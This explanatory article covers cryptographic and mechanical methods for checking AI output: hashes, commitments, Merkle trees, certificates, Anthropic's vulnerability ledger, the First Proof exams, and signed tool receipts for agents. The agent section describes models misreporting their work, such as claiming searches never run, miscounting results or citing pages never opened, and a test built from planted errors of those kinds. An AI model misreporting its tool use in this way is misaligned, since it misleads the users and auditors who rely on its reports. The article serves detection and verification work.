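# Cryptographic and mechanical methods for verifying AI-generated analysis

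## What can be checked about an AI-written analysis, and the tools for checking it

Verifying an AI-generated analysis means checking what an AI system has produced, such as a report, a mathematical proof or a list of software flaws, without having to trust the system or the company that runs it. The usual way is to have a competent person work through the analysis. That still works, but a language model can write in a minute what takes a person a day to check, so researchers have borrowed methods from two older fields. Cryptography has methods for making any change to a file detectable and for showing who vouched for the file. Theoretical computer science has methods for attaching evidence to an answer so that a small, simple program can confirm the answer. Each method establishes something precise, but often less than a reader would take the word "verified" to mean.

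An invented example makes the difference concrete. On 10 April 2025 somebody asks an AI system about the Philippine economy, supplies a file of official growth rates, and gets back a short note:

> The Philippine economy grew by 5.7 percent in 2024. Growth averaged 3.0 percent a year from 2020 to 2024. The central bank's interest rate cut caused last year's growth. Growth will exceed 5 percent next year. Model M wrote this note on 10 April 2025 from file F.

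### Five claims and four questions

The note contains five claims, each a single checkable statement. They are all written in the same flat tone but need quite different kinds of checking. It helps to separate four questions: provenance, computational integrity, source fidelity and truth.

Provenance is who or what produced an output, from which inputs, and when. The note's closing line is a claim of provenance, but nothing in the text supports it, because anyone can type those words under any text. Even if good evidence shows that M wrote the note from F on that day, the note may still be wrong about F.

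Computational integrity means that the stated program or model ran correctly on the stated input. Take the average. In the Asian Development Bank's *Key Indicators for Asia and the Pacific 2025* (2025) the growth rates for 2020 to 2024 are –9.5, 5.7, 7.6, 5.5 and 5.7 percent. They add up to 15.0, a fifth of that is 3.0, and so a program for the simple mean, run correctly, returns the figure in the note. But "averaged" could equally mean the steady yearly rate that would have taken the economy from its size in 2019 to its size in 2024. At constant 2018 prices, output went from 19,382.8 billion pesos to 22,244.4 billion, and

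(22,244.4 / 19,382.8)^(1/5) – 1 ≈ 0.028,

which is 2.8 percent. The two results differ because an economy that shrinks by 9.5 percent has to grow by 10.5 percent to get back to where it was, and the simple mean ignores this. Leave out 2020, the pandemic year, and the simple mean of the other four is 6.1 percent. None of these programs has a bug. Each passes a check against its own specification, the exact formal statement that a mechanical check tests, and a reader who sees only the word "averaged" cannot tell which specification that was.

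A language model can run flawlessly and still produce a false sentence. Running a trained model on an input is called inference, and the weights, the numbers learned in training, determine the output. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for checking the figures in AI answers, gives the hypothetical example of a model that puts Philippine growth in 2024 at 6 percent when the official figure is 5.7 percent. The model may have done every multiplication correctly, in which case re-running it would confirm the computation even though the figure is wrong.

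The failure there was one of source fidelity, which requires the output's account of a source to match what the source contains. Checking even a single number takes some care. The row of five growth rates contains 5.7 for both 2021 and 2024, so a program that only searched F for "5.7" would pass a note that had mixed up the years. Solatorio avoids this problem by tying each displayed figure to a record with separate fields for the indicator, country, year, value and unit.

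Sources also change. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *GDP Expands by 5.2 Percent in the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025), released on 30 January 2025, puts growth for 2024 at 5.6 percent. Flores (2025) reported in *Philippines revises Q4 2024 GDP up to 5.3% y/y* that the agency raised the figure to 5.7 percent on 3 April. A faithful note written in February would have given 5.6. A model that wrote 5.7 in February would have failed the check against its source, though by luck its figure would have matched the official one in April. Such revisions are routine under the agency's standing policy, and it had earlier lowered growth for 2023 from 5.6 percent to 5.5.

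The remaining question is whether the claim is true, regardless of who made it or how they computed it. The growth figure describes the output of a country of some 113 million people, and the official number is an estimate of that output. A perfect match with the newest file shows what the statisticians currently estimate, which is good enough for most readers, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Solatorio acknowledges this and does not promise that a dataset is "true".

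The gap between fidelity and truth is much wider for the claim that the interest rate cut caused the growth. Interaksyon's *BSP cuts rates, sees inflation easing* (2024) reports that the Philippine central bank lowered its key rate by a quarter of a percentage point to 6.25 percent on 15 August 2024, and that its governor, Eli Remolona, said the outlook supported a less restrictive policy. A program could check all of this against the article. The timing gives some reason to doubt that the cut caused the growth. BusinessWorld reported growth of 5.2 percent in both the third and the fourth quarter, against 5.6 percent for the whole year as first published, so the economy must have grown faster before the cut than after it. This does not refute the claim, because growth might have been lower still without the cut, and no file records how the economy would have done in that case.

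When M wrote the forecast, there was no outcome to check it against. It did not look rash, because the government was then aiming for growth of 6 to 8 percent in both 2025 and 2026, according to the Manila Bulletin's *2024 Philippine GDP growth nudged up to 5.7%*. Growth in 2025 was 4.4 percent, according to GMA News' *PH economy misses growth target anew, slows down to 4.4% in 2025*. For 2026, the forecast year, Xinhua's *Philippine Q3 growth slows to 2.1 pct* (2026) gives 2.5 percent for January to September. If the four quarters counted equally, fourth-quarter growth would have to be 12.5 percent for the year to reach 5 percent. The forecast is almost certainly wrong, and proving that M wrote it, that inference ran perfectly and that F was an exact copy of the official file would not change that.

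### Hashes and commitments

Most of the cryptographic tools use hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a fixed-length string, which is always the same for the same input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the hash function SHA-3-512 to fingerprint the entries in a public ledger of software flaws. Each hash is 512 bits long, or 128 characters in hexadecimal. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* uses the technical term for the input, "preimage".

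With a good hash function, changing one digit of a file flips about half of the bits in its fingerprint. Some files must share a fingerprint because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but nobody can find two that do. The best general attack is to hash different files until two fingerprints match, which takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit fingerprint. For 512 bits, that is a 78-digit number.

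For the note on the Philippines, a hash can identify which file F was. If the operator publishes the hash of F next to the note, a reader who later gets the January and April files can hash both and see which one matches. The reader needs an exact copy of the file, because a stray space at the end of a line changes the hash as completely as a revised growth rate does. A table with the same numbers in a different file won't match.

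Now suppose the forecaster wants to fix the prediction in April 2025 and keep it secret until the result is in. The tool for this is a commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define it as an algorithm that takes a message m and a uniformly random value, here r, and returns a value c:

c = Commit(m; r).

The forecaster publishes c and later opens the commitment by revealing m and r. Anyone can then rerun the algorithm to check that it produces c. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different messages. A common construction hashes r followed by m, with r at a fixed length of, say, 256 bits. Binding then follows from the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, while hiding depends on r.

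Without the random value r, the published hash can reveal the forecast. Suppose the question is whether growth in 2026 will exceed 5 percent, and the forecaster publishes the hash of "yes" or "no" alone. Anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A numerical forecast is almost as easy to recover, because there are only 201 growth rates with one decimal place between –10.0 and 10.0, and a laptop can hash them all in far less than a second. If r is hashed together with the forecast, a reader would have to guess r as well, and it has 2^256 possible values.

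A message can be any file, including a model's weights. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company whose customers worry that it will quietly replace a model that passed an audit. The company can rule this out by publishing a commitment to the model's weights and attaching to each later answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, let the company do this while keeping the weights secret.

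Binding applies to each commitment separately, so a forecaster can publish one commitment to "yes" and another to "no", then open only the correct one a year later without breaking any rule of the scheme. Readers can protect themselves only by knowing how many commitments the forecaster made and insisting on seeing all of them opened. c also doesn't carry a reliable date. To establish when it was made, someone other than the forecaster has to have seen it at the time.

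### Signatures and Merkle trees

A public-key signature shows who made a commitment, which the commitment alone does not. The operator of model M keeps a private key for signing messages and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. Cryptographers require that an attacker who has already obtained valid signatures on messages it chose still be unable to sign any new message. Solatorio relies on this property in an extension of PCN, where a data provider signs its figures so that nobody between the provider and the reader can alter them without detection.

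A message authentication code does a similar job to a signature, but with a single key that the sender and recipient share. It is faster than a signature and works well for detecting tampering with traffic between two machines. However, it can't prove to a third party who wrote a message, because the key that checks a code can also create one. If a client shows a journalist a note that appears to come from the operator, with a valid code, the journalist can't tell whether the client wrote the note and computed the code.

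The operator can sign a short record, called a receipt, containing the hash of the note, the hash of F, the name of the model and the date. The receipt gives the reader somebody to hold responsible, which is valuable, but its content is only as reliable as the operator. If the operator ran a cheaper model and wrote "M" in the record anyway, the signature would still be valid. Attestation, in which a hardware key signs a statement about the software running on a machine, is an attempt to replace trust in the operator with trust in the hardware and its maker.

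Evidence about separate steps must also be linked. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) covers cryptographic methods for every stage of an AI system's life, from data collection through training and inference to "unlearning", the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. It concludes that tools must be "linkable" across processes, not just efficient for one. In the Philippine example, the file that the statistics office signed and the file named in the operator's receipt must have the same hash. If the hashes differ, the reader has two valid signatures about different files but no evidence of how the official data got into the note.

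A statistics office has a great many figures, and a reader usually wants to check one. The Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the office sign a single hash for the whole table. The office hashes every entry, pairs up the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries w, x, y and z, and H for the hash function, the steps are:

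- P = H(H(w), H(x))
- Q = H(H(y), H(z))
- root = H(P, Q)

To show that y is in the table, the office provides y, H(z) and P. The reader hashes y, combines that hash with H(z) to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the signed root. This procedure, called an inclusion proof, takes two extra hashes for a table of four entries and one more each time the table doubles.

The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. A Merkle tree of that many entries would need at most 13 hashes per inclusion proof, because 7,349 is between 2^12 (4,096) and 2^13 (8,192). At 64 bytes per hash, the proof would take up at most 832 bytes, compared with about 470,000 for the full list of hashes.

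For this reason, Solatorio suggests using Merkle proofs for large statistical tables. Such a proof shows only that a value is in the signed table, so a mistyped growth rate in the table has just as valid a proof as a correct one.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

None of the tools described so far shows whether a claim about the world is true. Some of these claims can be checked directly, without relying on provenance.

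A certificate is extra evidence, delivered with an answer, that makes the answer easy to check. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Someone given the factors can confirm this with one multiplication, while someone dividing 8051 by each prime in turn would need 23 divisions to find the first factor. The check works wherever the factors came from. A person may have noticed that 8051 is 90² – 7², or a model run by someone dishonest may have guessed. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a computer can multiply its two factors in a tiny fraction of a second, but the published methods for finding them on ordinary computers would run for longer than anyone could wait.

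Certifying that a number is prime is harder than certifying that it is composite, because a prime such as 8053 has no factors to show other than 1 and itself. Vaughan Pratt proved in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) that every prime still has a short certificate, though understanding why it works takes more mathematics.

Computer scientists describe such exchanges in terms of a prover, who makes a claim and supplies evidence, and a verifier, the party or program that accepts or rejects it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the two exchange messages, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). A proof system must be complete, meaning that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure. It must also be sound, meaning that if the statement is false, the verifier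 accepts only with a stated, very small probability, whatever the prover tries. That probability is zero in the example of the factors of 8051.

Checking can take much less computation if the verifier accepts a small probability of error. In a method Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s, a prover claims that the product of two large square tables of numbers, A and B, is C. The verifier picks a random column v of zeros and ones, computes Bv, then A(Bv), and compares the result with Cv. If C is wrong, the comparison fails at least half the time. After twenty rounds with fresh random columns, a wrong C has less than one chance in a million of passing them all. For tables of a thousand rows and columns, the twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while the standard method of computing the product takes a billion. Checking an AI model is a similar problem, because inference consists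 largely of multiplying such tables. The prover must fix C before learning v, because a prover who knows v in advance can build a false C that passes. A commitment to C can enforce this order.

Luck and colleagues list a stronger requirement, knowledge soundness, under which an accepting verifier can conclude that the prover has the evidence. Some tests show that a number is composite without finding a factor, so a prover can know that 8051 is composite and have no factors to offer. The distinction matters a great deal in the insurance example, because the customer wants to know that the company holds weights that give the stated answer and that these are the weights it committed to, not just that such weights exist.

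The average in the Philippine note could come with a certificate made up of the five growth rates and the formula, which are enough for anyone to recompute it. The growth figure could come with a signed record and an inclusion proof, which certify that it matches the official table. No one knows of a certificate that would let a simple program confirm the sentence about the interest rate cut.

Software that produces evidence for its own answers predates language models. *Certifying Algorithms for Recognizing Interval Graphs and Permutation Graphs* (Dieter Kratsch, Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and Jeremy Spinrad, 2003) discusses certifying algorithms, which output a solution together with a proof that it is correct. Suppose a program has to decide whether the guests at a party can sit at two tables so that no two enemies share one. If the answer is yes, the program prints the seating plan.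 If the answer is no, it prints a ring of an odd number of guests, each the enemy of the next, who cannot be split between two tables without seating enemies together. Either way, the host can check the answer without reading the program, and if a bug produces a wrong answer, the evidence fails the check. Checking the evidence has to be simpler than solving the original problem. Otherwise any program would qualify, because the host could check its answer by running it again.

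Proof-carrying code applies the same thinking to programs from strangers. George Necula and Peter Lee presented it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), using packet filters as the example. A packet filter is a small program that a user gives to the kernel, the core of an operating system, to select network traffic. A faulty program inside the kernel can corrupt everything else on the machine, so Necula and Lee had each filter come with a formal proof that it obeys the kernel's safety policy. The kernel checks the proof before running the filter and does not need to know who wrote it. Proof assistants, which mathematicians now use to check every step of a proof, apply the same division of labour to theorems. Solatorio named PCN after proof-carrying code, but the resemblance is loose, because PCN supports a figure by matching it to a record, not by proving a theorem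 about the world. Necula and Lee's proof covers only the safety policy, so a filter that never touches forbidden memory but selects the wrong packets still passes the check.

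## Hash commitments to unpublished findings: Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

People who find a security flaw usually cannot publish it straight away, because anyone who reads a full description can attack computers that still have the flaw. By custom, they tell the software's maintainers privately and give them some weeks to write a fix. Until then, they have nothing to show the public. Anthropic faced this problem on an unusual scale in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company did not plan to release it generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported thousands of serious flaws when maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the model's findings. The researchers left out most of the details and admitted that this made some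 of their claims hard to verify.

Carlini and colleagues published a list of 15 hashes, each the fingerprint of an unpublished document that was either a report on a flaw or a working attack. They promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw, a procedure cryptographers call commit-and-reveal. In a footnote, they point out that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

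Anthropic explains the scheme's security by pre-image resistance, meaning that nobody can work back from a hash to an unpredictable input. This keeps the documents secret, but it does not stop Anthropic from preparing two documents with the same hash and later revealing the more convenient one. Preventing that depends on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding any two files whose hashes match. For the 224-bit April hashes, finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, which makes the swap impractical.

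On 22 May, Anthropic opened a public ledger with a separate hash for each finding. Anthropic says it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by then.

### One finding, from hash to disclosure

One finding that Anthropic has since made public, ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2, concerns OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Programs can use OpenSSL to check the signature on a message. If a certain list inside the message is empty, OpenSSL frees a block of memory that belongs to the calling program, which may keep using it. An attacker who can get data into that block before the program uses it again may be able to crash the program or take it over.

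Under the ledger's rules, a finding like this begins as a text document with labelled fields. Anthropic sorts the fields and leaves no spaces between them, so that everyone who hashes the same content gets the same result. The fields include the project, the exact version of the code, the flaw's location in the code, the time of discovery, a description of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. They also include severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm, and the hash of the file that triggers the flaw. Anthropic hashes the whole document with SHA-3-512.

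At first the public sees only that hash, a date and a status, and can't tell which software the finding concerns. For example, a row dated 1 November 2026 has a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b and the status "pre-disclosure".

Once Anthropic has sent its report to the maintainers, the status changes to "disclosed", which at this point means disclosed only to them. The severity ratings and discovery date also appear. A row from 31 October beginning 0148f65dd05a shows that Claude and the outside firm both rated the flaw high, but the project's name is still hidden.

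Finally, when the disclosure window closes, the ledger names the project and the type of bug, and links to a page where readers can download the original document, hash it, and compare the result with the 128 characters in the ledger. The deadline is 90 days for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. From then on, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with extensions in some cases and earlier publication if a fix comes out first.

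A match shows that the document is identical to the one Anthropic hashed. The document includes the severity ratings from that time, so Anthropic cannot quietly change them later. If Anthropic revises a rating, the page shows the old rating next to the new one.

Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, if it learns that the issue was already known, or if someone edits the document. An edited document has a new hash, so it needs a new entry. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate if another of its own findings turns out to be the same bug. In both cases the hash stays in the ledger.

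### Where the correctness figures come from

On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic's other figures for that day come from several kinds of evidence:

| Stage | Findings | Evidence behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude's output before any review |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Work by six security firms |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 (94.2%) | The firms' verdicts |
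| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 reports after outside review, 3,225 sent directly |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers' replies |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes the maintainers released |

The hashes support none of these figures, because the sealed rows would look the same if Anthropic had hashed 7,349 pages of random characters. The evidence for the 94.2 percent figure is that the outside firms reproduced the problems and judged them real.

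For many flaws, reproduction is close to mechanical. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects them as the program runs. The file that triggers the error is then a certificate, since anyone can run the program on it and check that the error occurs. When the team sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every one was real. Logic flaws are harder to verify because they may not cause a crash. If a website lets somebody log in without a password, a person has to decide what the program was meant to do.

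People also disagree about which real bugs are security flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, describes how the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, responded to five findings from Mythos. They accepted one as a vulnerability, classed one as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false.

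The 94.2 percent includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms gave priority to findings of critical and high severity, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they have not reviewed. It also does not cover the 3,225 direct reports, 63 percent of the total, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives. In May, Anthropic said it had sent all its direct reports at the maintainers' request, but the November label no longer mentions a request.

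Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating in 88 percent of 1,868 cases, but the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

Some findings take longer to check than to discover. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on deliberately weakened versions of several ciphers. The attack on one of them, LEA, runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, so a sceptic can choose a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. The attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, needs 2^105 chosen messages, too many for anyone ever to run it. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Hashing the model's argument on the first day would have made later changes to the text detectable, but it would not have shortened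 the researchers' work.

### Secrecy without a random value

Anthropic's list of the fields in each document does not include the random value that normally keeps a commitment's contents hidden. Their secrecy therefore depends on how hard the document is to guess.

Much of the document is easy to guess, since the project is probably well known, there are few types of bug, and there are four levels of severity. But to guess the rest, someone who suspects a flaw in OpenSSL would have to reproduce every word of the description and the 256-bit hash of a file they have never seen. This is infeasible for a full report, but the protection is weaker for a sparse one, because Anthropic records any unknown or uncommitted field as "null". Anyone who obtained a leaked copy of the exact document could also confirm that it was genuine by hashing it. Hashing the document together with a 32-byte random value,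 stored separately until the reveal, would address both problems with little extra work.

### Opening only the successes

Committing to both "yes" and "no" and then opening only the correct answer is called selective opening, and it works for longer forecasts too. Ten football matches that can't end in a draw have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of results. A forecaster can publish a hash of each set before the matches, then open only the correct one afterward and appear to have predicted all ten results.

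Lucky guesses are less worrying with software flaws, because an opened document has to name a place in the code and explain how to trigger the error. Hiding mistakes is a more likely abuse. A company could hash every report its model writes, open only the correct ones, and let readers think the model is nearly always right.

A complete public list makes this harder. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so readers can count the withdrawn entries as well as the fixed ones. Garrity did so in September 2026 and found 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 marked as duplicates. Because more entries were withdrawn than fixed, Garrity questioned the 91.4 percent accuracy rate Anthropic was then reporting. The inference is weak, because an entry withdrawn after a change of wording isn't evidence about accuracy. But outsiders can't tell those cases from real errors. If Anthropic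 withdraws an entry before revealing the document, the public sees only the hash and the date.

Findings are also selected before they enter the ledger, which covers those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In the ledger's earlier form, according to Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic published a hash once an outside firm had validated the finding. It may never have published hashes for the 367 findings that the firms reviewed and did not confirm. The ledger could measure how often the model is right only if Anthropic hashed every candidate before anyone reviewed it.

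Hashes also hide duplicate reports. Two reports on the same bug in slightly different words have completely different hashes, so only someone who can read both will notice the duplication. Anthropic found many such pairs in the autumn. Its November totals for reported and acknowledged flaws were lower than October's because it had stopped counting the duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

### Proving the date

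Each row has a "date committed". In the November version, Anthropic says that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A reader would naturally take it as the day the hash appeared. Anthropic made a stronger claim in May, when it said that the ledger allowed it to prove both that a finding existed and when it made the commitment.

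The difference matters when two people find the same flaw. Suppose a maintainer publishes a fix on 3 June, and the ledger has a hash for that flaw dated 1 June. If outsiders saw the hash on 1 June, Anthropic must have known about the flaw before the fix was published. If the hash first appeared in August, somebody could have written the report after reading the fix. Garrity counted 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and noted that the ledger had received only two bulk updates. Independent discovery is plausible in those 18 cases, but the company's own dates cannot confirm it.

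Sometimes there is better evidence of a discovery outside the ledger. Carlini and colleagues described a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system in their April post. Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the flaw was still missing from the ledger in June, and Anthropic's dashboard listed it by November. The post itself shows that Anthropic found the flaw first, but a hash added after April does not, since anyone could have written the hashed document from the post.

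The general remedy is a trusted timestamp, in which someone other than the finder vouches for the date. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, sets out one method. The finder sends the hash to a timestamping authority, an organisation that keeps an accurate clock. The authority signs the hash together with the current time, without seeing the document. The finder can no longer backdate the hash without the authority's help, but readers have to trust the authority to be honest and keep its private key safe.

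OpenTimestamps, which the programmer Peter Todd launched in 2016, uses the Bitcoin blockchain in place of an authority. Its servers collect hashes from many users, combine them in a Merkle tree and put the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps the inclusion proof for their hash. A forger who wanted to backdate a hash would have to rewrite an old block and redo the computing work for all the blocks after it. Bitcoin's block timestamps can be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters in a dispute about days.

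One timestamp on a hash of the whole ledger would date every entry in it. Anthropic already publishes a single hash of the data behind each snapshot of its dashboard, and a reader could submit that hash to OpenTimestamps without asking the company.

A timestamp shows only that the document was written by a certain date. Each document also names the version of the software in which Claude found the flaw, so it cannot have been written before that version existed. Neither date identifies who found the flaw, because anyone can timestamp a hash copied from somebody else.

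### First Proof: the examiners commit

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians used the reverse arrangement to test AI systems. One of them, Daniel Spielman, complained to Scientific American that nearly all the papers on people using language models came from the companies that make the models, so the group wrote its own exam. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that came up in the group's research. The mathematicians had already solved each one, with an unpublished proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, on 13 February. In the meantime anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

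The encryption kept entrants from copying the answers and gave the public some assurance that the examiners had not changed them after seeing the entries. But encryption does not always bind examiners to one set of answers, because with some common ciphers a person can prepare an encrypted file that opens to two different texts under two different keys. To rule this out, examiners can also publish a hash of the answers.

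Readers could not tell from the encrypted files how the examiners had chosen the questions. Abouzaid and colleagues tested about 20 on models from Google and OpenAI and kept ten. This sent the questions, but not the answers, through both companies' servers before publication. The researchers understood the terms of service to mean that Google would keep the test conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

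The main difficulty was marking the entries. A research question can have several correct proofs, so a proof that differs from the sealed one may still be right, and an expert has to read it. The first round had no formal grading, only an online discussion. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported no clear success for the AI systems. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the submitted proofs were almost impossible to vet, and in some cases nobody could tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

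The organisers changed the procedure for the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran the tests themselves between 28 May and 1 June, on fresh cloud machines, giving each system 24 hours and no human help. They released the problems only after the grading, so they no longer needed to publish encrypted answers. About 30 referees marked 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs, meaning repairs that a referee would trust a competent mathematician to make without a second review. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

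The problem authors also wrote down in advance what was new about their proofs and how hard they expected the problems to be. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had recently solved in print. He wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would impress him greatly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and several solutions followed his wording closely without citing him. On the other problems, Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that AI solutions often covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but the hardest steps only briefly.

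In October a third round tested five systems. The best, an academic team's program called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved by at least one system, setting aside citations and writing. Wrong answers lost points this time, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they could not solve it. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36. Thirty expert reviewers met in person for two days to grade the five systems' solutions.

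## Signed receipts for an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that can use programs, called tools, to do things like search a mailbox, run code or open a web page. When it finishes, it reports what it did and what it found, and it can be wrong about both. Models sometimes describe a search they never ran, or miscount the results of one they did run. A hash of the report can reveal later changes to its wording but not whether the search took place, so checking the report requires a separate record of what the tools did.

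*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gets this record from the runtime, the conventional program that surrounds the model. A model can only produce text, so to search a mailbox it writes a request, and the runtime runs the search and returns the results as text. The runtime therefore has information about what happened that doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. In NabaOS, the system Basu proposes, the runtime signs a receipt for each tool call before passing the results to the model.

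### What a receipt contains

In Basu's main example, a user asks an agent to look for emails from someone called Alice. The receipt for the search has nine fields:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for this call |
| Tool name | email_search |
| Input hash | Hash of the search terms |
| Output hash | Hash of the raw results |
| Result count | 3 |
| Facts | Sender: Alice; subject: Deadline update |
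| Timestamp | Time of the call, in milliseconds |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds |
| Signature | A code computed with a secret key |

The runtime picks out the facts by fixed rules, which programmers write separately for each tool. What Basu calls the signature is strictly a message authentication code:

HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)

HMAC is a standard way of building a message authentication code from a hash function. The runtime hides the key from the model, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a search that never happened. It can make up a receipt number, but the runtime will find no receipt with that number.

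The formula leaves out the result count and the facts, although Basu writes that any change to the count would invalidate the signature. If programmers followed the formula as printed, anyone able to edit the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. The model can't exploit this because it can't reach the stored receipts, but the change could mislead an auditor months later. An auditor who still has the raw search results can hash them, compare the hash with the signed one in the receipt, and recount the emails, but signing every field would be simpler.

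### Checking a claim against its receipt

Basu asks the model to end each answer with a list of its factual claims, labeling each claim with a category of evidence and the number of the receipt it relies on. The categories come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which began classifying sources of knowledge around the second century. The runtime uses the category to choose which check to perform.

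"Alice sent you 3 emails" is a direct observation. The runtime finds the receipt, checks its signature, and compares "3" with the result count and "Alice" with the recorded sender. If the model had written 5, the comparison would fail.

The check can still pass a false sentence. If the agent searches for "deadline" and finds one email from Alice and two from Bob, the result count is 3 and Alice is among the senders. A program that compares the two fields separately will accept that Alice sent three emails. To prevent this, the program has to require that the count and the sender belong to a single record. A search for 5.7 in the Philippine growth table has the same weakness and the same remedy. An email search that stops after the first page of results has a different problem, since its receipt is valid but the count is too low.

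For an inference such as "Alice seems stressed about the project," the runtime checks only that the search returned emails from Alice. The user sees that the claim is an inference and has to judge whether the emails support it, because NabaOS does not test the agent's reasoning.

If the agent reports that no emails matched, the receipt must show a result count of zero. This check catches a model that overlooks or ignores what the tool returned, but not a badly chosen search, because a search for "Alcie" instead of "Alice" also returns nothing and gets a valid receipt.

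To illustrate a cited source, Basu uses the statement that interest rates will probably rise, according to Reuters. The runtime checks for a receipt showing that the agent opened a Reuters page. It does not compare the statement with the page, so the statement passes even if the agent misunderstood what it read.

NabaOS marks a claim with no supporting receipt as "ungrounded". The label doesn't mean the claim is false, since 71.2 percent of the ungrounded claims in Basu's test were correct. Of the "fully verified" answers, 98.7 percent were correct, and most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data.

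### The test with planted errors

Basu tested the system on 1,800 agent answers with simulated tool results, divided equally between English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 had a planted error. There were six types of error, with 200 answers for each:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
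| A wrong fact, such as the sender's name | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as an observation | 82.3% |
| A web address the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Checking an answer against the receipts took less than 15 milliseconds, and the system wrongly flagged 4 percent of correct answers. The best alternative tested, a program trained to recognise suspicious answers from features of the text, caught 68 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of correct answers.

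The system fetches each cited page again to catch invented web addresses. Basu also proposes this check for autonomous agents whose tool calls the runtime doesn't control. The check adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. It had the lowest success rate because some websites block automated visits and some pages change or disappear.

The system missed some of the 200 invented tool calls, which is odd because each one referred to a receipt that did not exist, and Basu describes the lookup as deterministic. The misses probably happen before the lookup, when the program works out what a sentence claims. For example, Basu reports that the program sometimes misread large numbers in Chinese, which groups them by ten thousands instead of thousands. Its detection rate in Chinese was 88.7 percent, the lowest of the four languages.

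The published rates are also inconsistent. The six types of error were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, 87.2 percent. Basu gives 91 percent, in line with the average over the four languages, but both averages cover the same 1,200 answers and should agree. A rate of 94.2 percent on 200 answers would also mean 188.4 answers. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the fractional count but not the gap of more than three points, so it is safer to treat the rates as approximate.

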